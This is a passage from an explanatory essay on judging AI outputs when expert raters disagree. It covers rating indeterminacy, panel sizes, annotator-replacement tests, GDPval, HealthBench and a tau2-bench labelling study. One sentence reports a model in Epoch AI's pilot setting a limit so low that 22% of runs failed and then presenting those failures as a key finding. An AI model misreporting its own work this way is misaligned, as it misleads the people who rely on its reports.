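| A | Safety first: could this response hurt someone? | 4.19 |
| B | Engagement: will the person go on to seek help? | 3.76 |
| C | Cultural context: does it suit this user's circumstances, and does it admit what an AI can't know? | 3.64 |

A and C rated the boundaries factor differently because they used different frameworks. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2, and averaging those scores would give a 3, which neither of them believed was right. C gave high marks only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They could easily have agreed on whether a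 reminder was present, but they differed on whether it should be required. Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion could settle this only by making one of them give up a defensible position.

The study is better evidence of deep disagreement than of its cause. Each framework had only one representative, so the effect of the framework can't be separated from that psychiatrist's personal habits. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so we don't know how consistent their ratings would have been on a second reading. They also explained their ratings after giving them, and people can produce coherent reasons for a careless score. C gave the highest scores on the two harm factors, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that C saw the most potential for harm. But elsewhere they describe 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean that C saw the least.

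### Rating indeterminacy

A single rater may also find several ratings correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem, which they call rating indeterminacy, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. For example, a rater may think that a comment could reasonably count as toxic or harmless, depending on the cultural context, but the form allows only one answer.

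A split vote can have two meanings. Suppose ten experts say whether a proposal is original, and six say yes. Six may be sure that it is and four sure that it isn't, or all ten may find both answers reasonable, with six happening to tick "yes". The recorded votes are identical in both cases, even though a model that answers "no" contradicts six experts in the first and none in the second.

Guerdan and colleagues express this as

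O = F(Eθ).

Here θ describes the sets of answers that raters would consistently endorse if they worked carefully, E describes their mistakes, and F describes how they pick one answer from a set when the form allows only one. Evaluators usually see only O, the resulting votes. To get closer to θ, they can ask each rater to tick every answer they find reasonable. The paper calls the ticked answers a response set.

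This affects which model an evaluator chooses as a judge. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear cases and 40 are ambiguous, and people call all 40 toxic when they must choose. Judge X labels every clear case correctly and marks the other 40 as ambiguous, but calls them harmless when it must choose. Judge Y gets ten clear cases wrong and marks the 40 ambiguous comments as plainly toxic. An evaluator comparing forced choices would select Y, which agrees with people on 90 comments to X's 60, even though X matches people's response sets on all 100 comments and Y on only 50.

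Guerdan and colleagues found an effect of this kind when five commercial language models judged the toxicity of text. Standard methods selected a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for indeterminacy. Their model assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate, which is doubtful for a panel whose members differ in experience.

### How many raters a distribution needs

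One objection is that a few raters can't show how opinion is distributed in a profession. If a profession splits 60/40 on a question, a majority of a three-person panel will choose the less popular answer 35% of the time, and the panel will be unanimous 28% of the time.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, tested how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters. Their simulator drew on real ratings, including 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. They varied the total number of items and the number of raters per item, from one to 500, and checked whether the evaluation could reliably detect a difference between two models. Evaluators often needed more than ten raters per item, rather than the usual one, three or five. But about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if evaluators divided them well.

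The best division between items and raters depends on the score. Extra items help more than extra raters when the score measures how well a model matches the majority vote, but evaluators need more raters per item when it measures how well the model captures the range of opinion. For example, suppose the score is the gap between the percentage a model predicts and the percentage the panel gives. If the true split is always 60/40 and the model predicts exactly that, panels of three will make it look wrong by 23 percentage points on average, because three people can't divide 60/40. Panels of fifteen reduce the average gap to 10 points, but adding more items with three raters each leaves it at 23.

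Cross-entropy needs only one rating per item, because each rating contributes its own penalty and the average over many items approaches the right value. But a single rating doesn't show how divided the experts are on that item, so the evaluator can't tell how close the model is to the best possible score.

This partly answers the objection, because comparing two models takes far less data than measuring the split on every item. It is uncertain how well the figures apply to experts, since the simulator used tasks such as spotting offensive comments. The psychiatrists' study collected 1,080 evaluations of whole responses, close to Korn and Welty's 1,000, but only three for each response. Ten psychiatrists each rating the same 108 responses would have produced the same number of evaluations and shown much more about how psychiatrists disagree.

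### STABLEVAL

When raters disagree, removing a few of them from the panel can change the ranking of AI systems. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that works like Dawid–Skene, but keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing the most likely one. If a response has a 50% chance of being correct, 30% of being partly correct and 20% of being wrong, it gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65 points. Using only the most likely label would give it 1. A system's score is the average over its responses, so one rater's change of mind moves it slightly and cannot add or remove a whole point.

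The researchers tested STABLEVAL on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between AI responses, where 65 raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses. When they repeatedly removed raters at random, a system's rank had a standard deviation of 0.20 places under STABLEVAL, compared with 0.22 under Dawid–Skene and 0.26 under majority voting. With all the raters included, STABLEVAL and majority voting put the six systems in the same order. On a small set of medical summaries with only two raters, STABLEVAL was the less stable method, at 0.59 places against 0.50. In two other datasets, the rankings did not change under any method, but each dataset compared only two systems.

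Bonagiri and colleagues describe disagreement as "signal to model", yet their method assumes that every response has one hidden level of correctness. It keeps the uncertainty about that level and treats differences between raters as departures from it. Psychiatrist C, who gave almost every response a 2 for boundaries, would have very little influence, because ratings that hardly vary give little information about which responses are better. If explicit reminders matter, the method would discount the only rater who insisted on them. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models could obscure genuine minority perspectives.

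### Telling a school of thought from a mistake

Evaluators who keep every judge's opinion must decide how to handle the mistaken ones. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from informative disagreement is an open challenge. The methods above can partly do this, but each fails in a recognisable way.

Aroyo and Welty label a rater as low quality if that person consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with anyone else. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying poor workers. This rule catches people who click at random, but it would also label a lone expert who is right as low quality, such as rater A in the earlier example. It would pass B and C, who agreed only because they shared a blind spot.

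Guerdan and colleagues count a rating as an error when it departs from what that rater would endorse after careful work. This standard doesn't depend on how many other raters agree, but it also doesn't count a false judgement as an error if the rater carefully and consistently endorses it.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their framework before they start rating. Evaluators could then check whether the ratings follow from it, and report results separately for each framework. This would be stronger evidence than interviews held afterwards, but it would still show only that a position is coherent.

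Examining the reasons behind a split can show how much of it could be resolved. In Aroyo and Welty's work, medical experts marked a sentence as saying that haemophilia causes a joint disease, because they knew that it does. Lay workers did not, because the sentence mentioned only a "relationship". Whether the experts were wrong depends on whether the question was about the sentence or the disease, so a clearer question would have removed the conflict. The psychiatrists' frameworks also contain factual claims. B believes that a safe but cold response makes people close the chat and not try again, which researchers could test. How much weight to give that risk against others would still be a matter of values.

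The objection is strongest when evaluators use the distribution of opinion as the target. Suppose 60% of dermatologists call a mole benign, 40% call it melanoma, and it is melanoma. A model that copies the 60/40 split has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits, while a model that correctly puts 99% on melanoma has 3.99 bits, where higher is worse. On questions with a right answer, this kind of scoring penalises an AI for being more accurate than its judges.

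If a tissue sample later settles the diagnosis, an evaluator can use the stored individual ratings to see which dermatologists were right, and whether they were the same ones each time. The evaluator can't work this out from the majority label alone.

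## The view that a model should be compared with a human expert

A clinic considering an AI model for photographs of moles can't take a tissue sample from every patient. In most cases it has always relied on the judgement of a dermatologist, who is sometimes wrong. Supporters of a third view conclude that evaluators can test whether the model could replace one expert on a panel without making the panel's judgements worse by the panel's own standards. This test requires neither the right answers nor a theory of why experts disagree.

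Suppose four dermatologists rate the same photographs of moles, and nobody has established which moles are cancerous. If three of the dermatologists agree with a model as often as they agree with the fourth, the ratings give them no reason to prefer their colleague's judgment to the model's. The same comparison works when a model produces the work and experts grade it alongside work by human professionals.

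### The discrepancy ratio

Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed an early measure of this sort for medical images, where experts often disagree strongly. In its simplest form the ratio is

(average difference between the model and an expert) / (average difference between two experts).

A value of 1 means the model differs from the experts as much as they differ from one another, and a lower value means it is closer to them than they are to each other.

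If the profession splits 60/40 on each of a set of proposals, two experts chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A model that always gives the majority answer will disagree with a random expert 40% of the time. The ratio of model-expert disagreement to expert-expert disagreement is therefore 0.40 / 0.48, or 0.83.

| Experts' split | Two experts differ | Ratio if the model always gives the majority answer | Ratio if the model tosses a coin |
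|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 48% | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| 90/10 | 18% | 0.56 | 2.78 |

The calculation uses no information about the experts except the percentage on each side. For yes-or-no questions, Lovchinsky and colleagues likewise found simple formulas that use aggregate statistics and no individual labels. The table also shows a weakness, which is that a coin flip gets almost the same ratio as an expert on proposals that split the experts 60/40.

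Lovchinsky and colleagues tested models on two medical imaging tasks. By this measure, the models did far better than the average human and better than the best expert in the data. How to interpret such a result depends on why the experts disagreed.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a yes-or-no test of whether a model is good enough to use, which an evaluator can't determine from a ratio. "Annotator" here means a rater.

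1. *Collect ratings.* At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and so does the model.
2. *Leave one person out.* Set aside expert C. For each item, work out what share of the remaining experts gave the same answer as C, and what share gave the same answer as the model. (For numerical scores, use the typical distance from the remaining experts' scores.)
3. *Count the items.* Find the percentage of items on which the model matched the remaining experts at least as well as C did, and the percentage on which C matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count for both.
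4. *Allow for cost.* Subtract a margin, ε, from C's percentage, because human ratings cost more. Then run a significance test to see whether the model's percentage is higher than this reduced figure.
5. *Repeat for every expert.* After a correction for running several tests, the share of experts whom the model beats is its winning rate. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose A, B and the model would fund a proposal and C would reject it. With C set aside, the model matches both A and B, and C matches neither, so the model does better on that proposal. Suppose that over 100 proposals the model does better on 15, C does better on 20, and they tie on 65. The model then does at least as well as C on 80% of the proposals, and C does at least as well as the model on 85%.

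Calderon and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. With a margin of 0.2, the model beats C comfortably (p ≈ 0.007 before the correction), even though C did better on more proposals. With a margin of 0.1, the model does not beat C (p ≈ 0.2). A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given the money it saves, not that it is as good as the expert. The margin is largest for experts because their time is the most expensive, but a clinic may have more to lose by replacing an expert than by replacing a crowd worker.

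Calderon and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results varied a lot between aspects of the same dataset. When rating photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on colour but struggled with shape, such as whether the lesion was asymmetrical. When rating emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models did well on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine aspects.

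The test requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in large projects. Its successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), drops this requirement. For each item, it draws a few of the human ratings at random and replaces one with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels with alpha for the mixed ones, and repeats this on resampled items. By default, the mixed panels are allowed up to 10% more disagreement than the all-human ones. If alpha for the humans is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so disagreement in the mixed panels can be as high as 0.66, which is an alpha of 0.34.

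Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%). The figure rose to 47.3% when each model used its best-performing prompt, though choosing the best of several attempts also selects some that passed by chance. In many of the passes, adding the model raised the panel's agreement.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the raters may have too little agreement for a model to preserve. The three psychiatrists' agreement about boundaries was 0.087, well below this threshold. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while poorly matching a smaller group of raters, so if one school of thought on a panel dissents, a model that doesn't reflect its views might still pass.

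### GDPval and blind preference

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares finished work by models and human experts. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. The main results come from 220 of the tasks.

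The graders work in the relevant occupation. Each sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks the pieces of work. One comparison takes over an hour. The researchers report how often graders judged a model's work to be as good as or better than a human professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original paper, at 47.6%.

Arora reported in *GDPVAL* (2025) that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to EconoTimes (2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own adaptation of GDPval, in which Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task while Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it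 did less work, not because it was less able.

The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from filenames but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised a model's work could have voted for or against it because a machine produced it.

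To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 if they called a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a preference from one and a tie from the other count as half agreement. By this measure, agreement was 70.8% between human graders and 65.7% between human graders and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

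Neither figure corrects for chance agreement. Two graders who ignored the work, but gave each verdict as often as the real graders do, would agree at least 50% of the time under this formula. The humans' agreement beyond chance is therefore at most (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.42 on the kappa scale. With the same 50% baseline, the automated grader's five-point shortfall is about a quarter of the humans' agreement beyond chance. The researchers considered kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less applicable because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and alpha both handle ordered scores.

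Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. The measurement therefore gets noisier as models approach human level, where evaluators most need it to be precise. The automated grader also agreed least with humans about capable OpenAI models, which is consistent with earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

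### The agreement ceiling

When evaluators score a rating model against a human panel, noise in the panel's ratings limits how well the model can do. Omar and colleagues point out that individual humans also disagree with the majority, so even a human would not get a perfect score. Without knowing the highest achievable score, an evaluator can't tell whether a score of 0.7 is poor or excellent.

The ceiling follows from the definition of reliability. Write one expert's score as

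score = C + e,

where C is the panel consensus for that item and e is that expert's own departure from it. Let a single expert's reliability be 0.5, so that C and e each account for half of the variation in scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of four such experts has a reliability of 0.8.

Suppose a model reproduces C exactly. Its correlation with the four experts' average is the square root of that average's reliability, √0.8, or 0.89. This is the agreement ceiling. The model makes no mistakes by the panel's standards, so the correlation is below 1 only because of noise in the four experts' judgments. The estimated ceiling for LMCA, a dataset discussed below, is 0.85.

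A fifth human expert does much worse. That expert's score is also noisy, so its correlation with the average is √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.63. The model uses no information about the work that the profession as a whole lacks, but it beats this expert and every other expert of the same reliability because its scores are less noisy.

This could explain how Lovchinsky and colleagues' models surpassed the best experts in their data. It also explains how a model can raise agreement in the AltRA-Test. In the example, two humans correlate with each other at 0.50, but the model correlates with each of them at 0.71.

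The same arithmetic can work against a good model. Suppose that the panel consensus correlates only 0.6 with the truth, and that a second model is always right. Its correlation with the four experts' average is 0.6 × 0.89, or 0.54, which is below the ordinary human's 0.63. If the experts' individual departures from the consensus are unrelated to the truth, the full comparison is:

| | Correlation with the four experts' average | Correlation with the truth |
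|---|---|---|
| Model that reproduces the consensus | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| A fifth human expert | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Model that is always right | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Recruiting more experts doesn't fix this. With an unlimited panel, the figures in the middle column become 1.00, 0.71 and 0.60, in the same order. The always-right model outscores the ordinary human only if the consensus correlates with the truth above 0.71, the square root of a single expert's reliability.

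The alternative annotator test has this preference for consensus built in. Calderon and colleagues proved that the judge that would score best on it always gives the majority answer, or the mean when the ratings are numbers. Departing from the majority can therefore only lower a model's score, even when the majority is wrong.

### Why weak and strong performers can look alike

Matching human experts is weak evidence of skill if almost anyone could match them. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens when experts are divided. The paper assumes that each expert independently gives the majority answer with probability p, so an expert's expected score against the majority is also p.

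On 100 yes-or-no items with p = 0.9, an expert would score 90 on average and coin flips would score 50. With p = 0.6, the expert's average falls to 60, so the lead over coin flips shrinks from 40 points to 10. Coin flips would then do at least as well as the expert in about 9% of such evaluations, and in nearly a third of evaluations with only 20 items.

Elangovan and colleagues looked for this effect in 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each image, and the majority label counted as correct. The study compared the scores of three other radiologists with those of AI models.

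Their most striking case is cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive diagnoses that are correct. Over all the images, the radiologists scored 0.68 and Gemini 3 scored 0.66. On the 162 images where all five radiologists had agreed, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35.

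This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the change in F1 comes largely from the rarity of the condition. Only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so Gemini's 13 or so false alarms were enough to lower its F1 sharply. In accuracy, the radiologists led by seven points on those images and six points overall. Kappa fell earlier for a similar reason, when fewer proposals were worth funding.

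Their results on support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are better evidence. About half the images in each group showed a device, so rarity can't explain the difference.

| How the five radiologists voted | Images | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

An evaluator who saw only the cases where the experts disagreed would think that Gemini 3 was nearly as good as a radiologist at spotting these devices. Elangovan and colleagues report a similar pattern in about 201,000 German breast screenings. But the human answers there came from the same doctors who had set the labels, so humans necessarily scored 100% whenever both doctors agreed.

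Noise also pulls preference scores towards 50%, understating both a strong model's lead and a weak model's deficit. Suppose that one piece of work in every GDPval comparison is actually better, that there are no ties, and that graders make mistakes independently. If they agree 70.8% of the time, each picks the worse piece about 18% of the time. A model whose work is actually better on 10% of tasks would then win 24% of comparisons, and one whose work is better on 90% would win 76%.

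Elangovan and colleagues recommend that evaluators report results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when overall scores are below 80%. This would have exposed Gemini's trouble with support devices. This approach works less well when the experts all agree because they share a mistake, and it gives the most weight to clear cases, which may not be the ones where people most need an expert.

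They also argue that when p is 0.6, humans and machines alike should expect to score about 60%. This treats a machine as one more expert from the same pool, but a model can do better than a single expert. Suppose the whole profession splits 60/40 on every item and five experts set the label by majority vote. The label will match the profession's majority view 68% of the time, so a model that always gives that view scores 68%, while a single expert scores 54%. Elangovan and colleagues cite simulations by Richie and colleagues in which models outscored humans by 67% to 57% when agreement was low, and attribute such results to chance. Chance is one explanation, but a model that was more consistent than the humans would also have scored higher.

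### What a user needs to know

Defenders of the comparison can accept this arithmetic and still reply that a user choosing between a model and an expert needs to know whether the model is at least as good. The clinic can use its dermatologist or the model, neither of which is always right. If other dermatologists would judge the model's readings at least as good as their colleague's, the clinic has little reason to hold the model to a higher standard.

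They can add that being less noisy is a real advantage. In the example above, the consensus and the model that reproduced it both correlated only 0.60 with the truth, but a human expert correlated only 0.42. A patient who sees only one reader would be better off with the model. This reply is strong wherever the consensus has some validity and nothing better is available.

Comparing a model with one expert is less appropriate when the model replaces a whole panel. Suppose a model is as good as one expert in the example, so its ratings correlate with the consensus at 0.71. Averaging four human experts raises the correlation to 0.89 because they make different mistakes. Averaging four copies of the model that give identical ratings leaves it at 0.71. Using different models would help only partly, since Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent ones. Both annotator tests cover replacing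 only one rater at a time, so passing them doesn't justify replacing the whole panel.

A user may also need to know whether work is good enough, which a preference score doesn't measure. The research organisation Epoch AI judged models on tasks from its own staff's jobs by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and that their work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard.

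These results are compatible with GDPval's, because GDPval's tasks supply the full context in the prompt, while Hong and colleagues required models to gather it themselves. The results also show why an employer might turn down a model that wins most blind comparisons. A lost comparison lowers the win rate by the same amount whether the model chose an ugly layout or reported a broken experiment as a discovery, but an employer would consider the false report worse.

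The defenders' reply is weakest when a model is more accurate than the experts. If the clinic were offered the always-right model from the example, it would compare the model's score of 0.54 with an ordinary dermatologist's 0.63 and keep the dermatologist. It would discover the mistake only by checking the readings against tissue samples.

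## The view that judgement should be replaced by written criteria or later outcomes

Supporters of a fourth view want evaluators to find an external check wherever they now rely on a panel's overall impression. In a clinic, for example, tissue samples would show which reader of moles is right more often. Evaluators can write criteria that a grader marks as met or not met, or they can wait for later outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or a treatment works.

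One argument for written criteria is that a single mark combines several decisions. To give a medical answer 7 out of 10, a grader must decide which facts matter, whether the answer includes them, and how serious each omission is. A rubric sets out in advance which facts matter and how much, so the grader only has to decide whether the answer includes them. If two graders still differ, the evaluator can see which criterion they disagreed on. A language model can also answer such narrow questions cheaply, many thousands of times. Psychiatrists have used written criteria for diagnosis since 1980 for similar reasons.

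### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies this idea to 5,000 realistic conversations about health. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. A group of 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 marks which criteria the reply meets. The reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

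Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to an open version of the test, explains the scoring using the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about doses | +4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
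| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

A reply that meets the four positive criteria and has neither fault scores 22/22. If it also invents clinical information, it scores 14/22, or 64%. If it has neither fault but leaves out the safety monitoring, it scores 15/22, or 68%. Whoever set these points judged that inventing clinical information is about as bad as failing to mention low blood sugar.

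*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines how far physicians agreed when applying the criteria. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether a reply met one of 34 criteria. Nearly every case had two graders, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on 65% of cases. Agreement of 77.5% therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36. This is somewhat above the single-rater figures of 0.09 to 0.30 for the three psychiatrists who used five-point scales, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. According to Inspect Evals, the 34 criteria cover behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, so agreement on HealthBench's thousands of other criteria may be lower.

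Some of the disagreement came from missing information. Physicians had separately agreed on labels for the kind of uncertainty in each conversation. Graders split on 28.0% of cases labelled ambiguous or short of context. They split on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Perhaps graders can agree that a reply should admit uncertainty even when they couldn't agree on a diagnosis. In Majumdar's terms, the uncertainty that raised disagreement was resolvable, and fuller conversations would reduce it. But these categories of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

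Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They treat the remaining 81.8% as noise specific to each case, which overstates the noise. Their statistical model has no term for real differences between replies, so it would leave a large remainder even if every pair of physicians agreed.

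GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro F1 was 0.709, while agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the conversation's theme. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of verdicts but score only about 0.44. As with any comparison against noisy raters, GPT-4.1 may have scored well because it was more consistent than the physicians rather than because it understood the replies better.

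A written rubric also does not make scores independent of the grader. Inspect Evals reran parts of HealthBench with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, as the grader. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.505, against 0.60 in the original paper. On the subset of hard conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, against 0.02. The reruns used samples of 250 conversations, but the reported standard error was 0.017, so sampling error is far too small to explain the second difference. The change of grader is the likely cause, though other details of the setup may have contributed.

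### Two people applying one written policy

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studies a case in which the criteria already existed as company rules. In tau2-bench, an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and a policy document states which changes it may make to the database. Im and a coworker independently labelled 120 of these episodes.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
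|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Was its decision to change or not change data right? | 75.0% | 0.477 | 0.526 |
| Did it follow the policy? (before a meeting) | 65.0% | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Did it follow the policy? (after the meeting) | 74.2% | 0.306 | 0.595 |

The two people agreed least on whether the agent had followed the policy, even though both had the same document. They met once to align their criteria and then relabelled every episode independently. Agreement rose by nine points, but kappa fell slightly because both now answered "yes" more often, which raised chance agreement from 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that estimates chance agreement differently, nearly doubled, so whether the meeting helped depends on the statistic used.

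At the meeting, the two people had also decided to judge only how things stood at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected itself now counted as compliant. They agreed more often partly because they had stopped judging the agent's earlier conduct, on which they could disagree.

HealthBench's physicians agreed 77.5% of the time on its criteria, with a kappa of about 0.36. The two labellers here agreed 74.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.306. The figures are close, even though one would expect much better agreement on HealthBench's criteria, which are much narrower than a whole policy. Two people labelling 120 episodes can't establish much, but they agreed best on the broad question of whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

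Model judges had more trouble with the policy than people did. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. A GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, passed six of them without the document. When given the document, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the people had judged entirely correct.

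Im also tried a rule that used no model and only compared whether a task called for a database change with whether the agent had made one. This rule caught all 11. The result supports the case for replacing judgement with mechanical checks, but someone still had to specify beforehand whether each task called for a change. The rule would also pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking.

### Choosing the criteria

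Tests of agreement examine how people apply criteria, which may be the wrong ones. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, use a social science framework in which researchers first define a vague concept precisely, then build an instrument such as a rubric, and then apply it. They asked blind and partially sighted people in Britain how AI images should depict a guide cane, and residents of two Indian states how images should depict objects such as a traditional racing boat. Graders who had never used a guide cane could agree perfectly about an image and still apply criteria that leave out what cane users care about.

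A rubric may not settle a disagreement like the three psychiatrists' dispute about disclaimers. Psychiatrist C would probably have given "reminds the user that it is an AI" many points and psychiatrist A none, so they would have the same argument again when setting the points. The rubric would still help, because an evaluator could score the models using both sets of points and report whether the models' ranking changed.

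A total score can also hide a fatal fault. In Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, the best models met 65% of the criteria, yet Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece. Averages over many replies have a similar problem. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

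Written criteria work well when someone can list the merits of the work beforehand. A rubric for research proposals might require a clear hypothesis, a control group and a justified sample size. A dull proposal could meet all three, while a proposal for a new kind of measurement might meet none because the researchers don't yet know what they will find. An evaluator could add "asks an important question", but graders would then have to make the judgement the rubric was meant to replace.

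### Waiting for the outcome

Judging work by its later outcomes doesn't require anyone to list its merits. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue that researchers on AI in education rely too heavily on agreement between raters, and propose "close-the-loop validity" as part of a standard that would reflect impact. Hardy and Kim checked judgements against outcomes by comparing lesson ratings with pupils' later learning. In 1970 the psychiatrists Robins and Guze proposed testing diagnoses partly by following patients over time.

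Forecasts are the simplest case. Suppose the three scientists who scored the proposal 8, 6 and 3 instead put the probability that its experiment will work at 80%, 60% and 30%. Each forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if it works | Score if it fails | Average if 60% of such experiments work |
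|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The scientist who says 60% is right about the chances and has the best average score, but never has the best score on any single proposal. If the three gave these same forecasts for many independent proposals, this scientist would need about 65 results to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the one who says 80%. If each experiment takes three years, evaluators using this method on an AI model would learn how good it was long after its developer had replaced it.

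Outcomes can also mislead because they have causes other than the thing being evaluated. Suppose 90% of mild cases of a disease and 40% of severe cases recover, whatever the treatment. Doctors give treatment A to 80 mild and 20 severe cases, and treatment B to 20 mild and 80 severe cases. Recovery is 80% under A and 50% under B, although neither treatment has any effect. Assigning patients to treatments at random solves this problem, but an evaluator usually can't assign research grants or careers that way. Citations, a common outcome measure for papers, may likewise depend on an author's fame.

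The judgement itself often determines which outcomes are observed. Suppose a panel funds 30 of 100 proposals and 15 succeed. An AI would have funded 20 of those 30, of which 12 succeeded, and 10 that the panel rejected. Nobody carried out those 10 projects, so the AI's success rate could be anywhere from 40% (12/30) to 73% (22/30). The panel's was 50%, so the evaluator can't tell which chose better. Funding a random sample of rejected proposals would narrow the range, but it would mean paying for some projects that the panel thought poor.

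Rare harms are especially hard to observe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but that experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI built the simulations to be difficult, so they may have exaggerated the problem. The experiments may also have included too few dangerous conversations to reveal it. The experiments measured only the model's responses, not whether anyone came to harm.

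### Computer-checked mathematics

In mathematics, computers can now check work that experts long judged. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that proofs written for people skip many obvious steps, while the proof checker Lean requires every one. Expert readers have to judge whether a skipped step is obvious. When someone translates the proof into Lean, the computer checks the steps, which tests the experts' earlier verdict.

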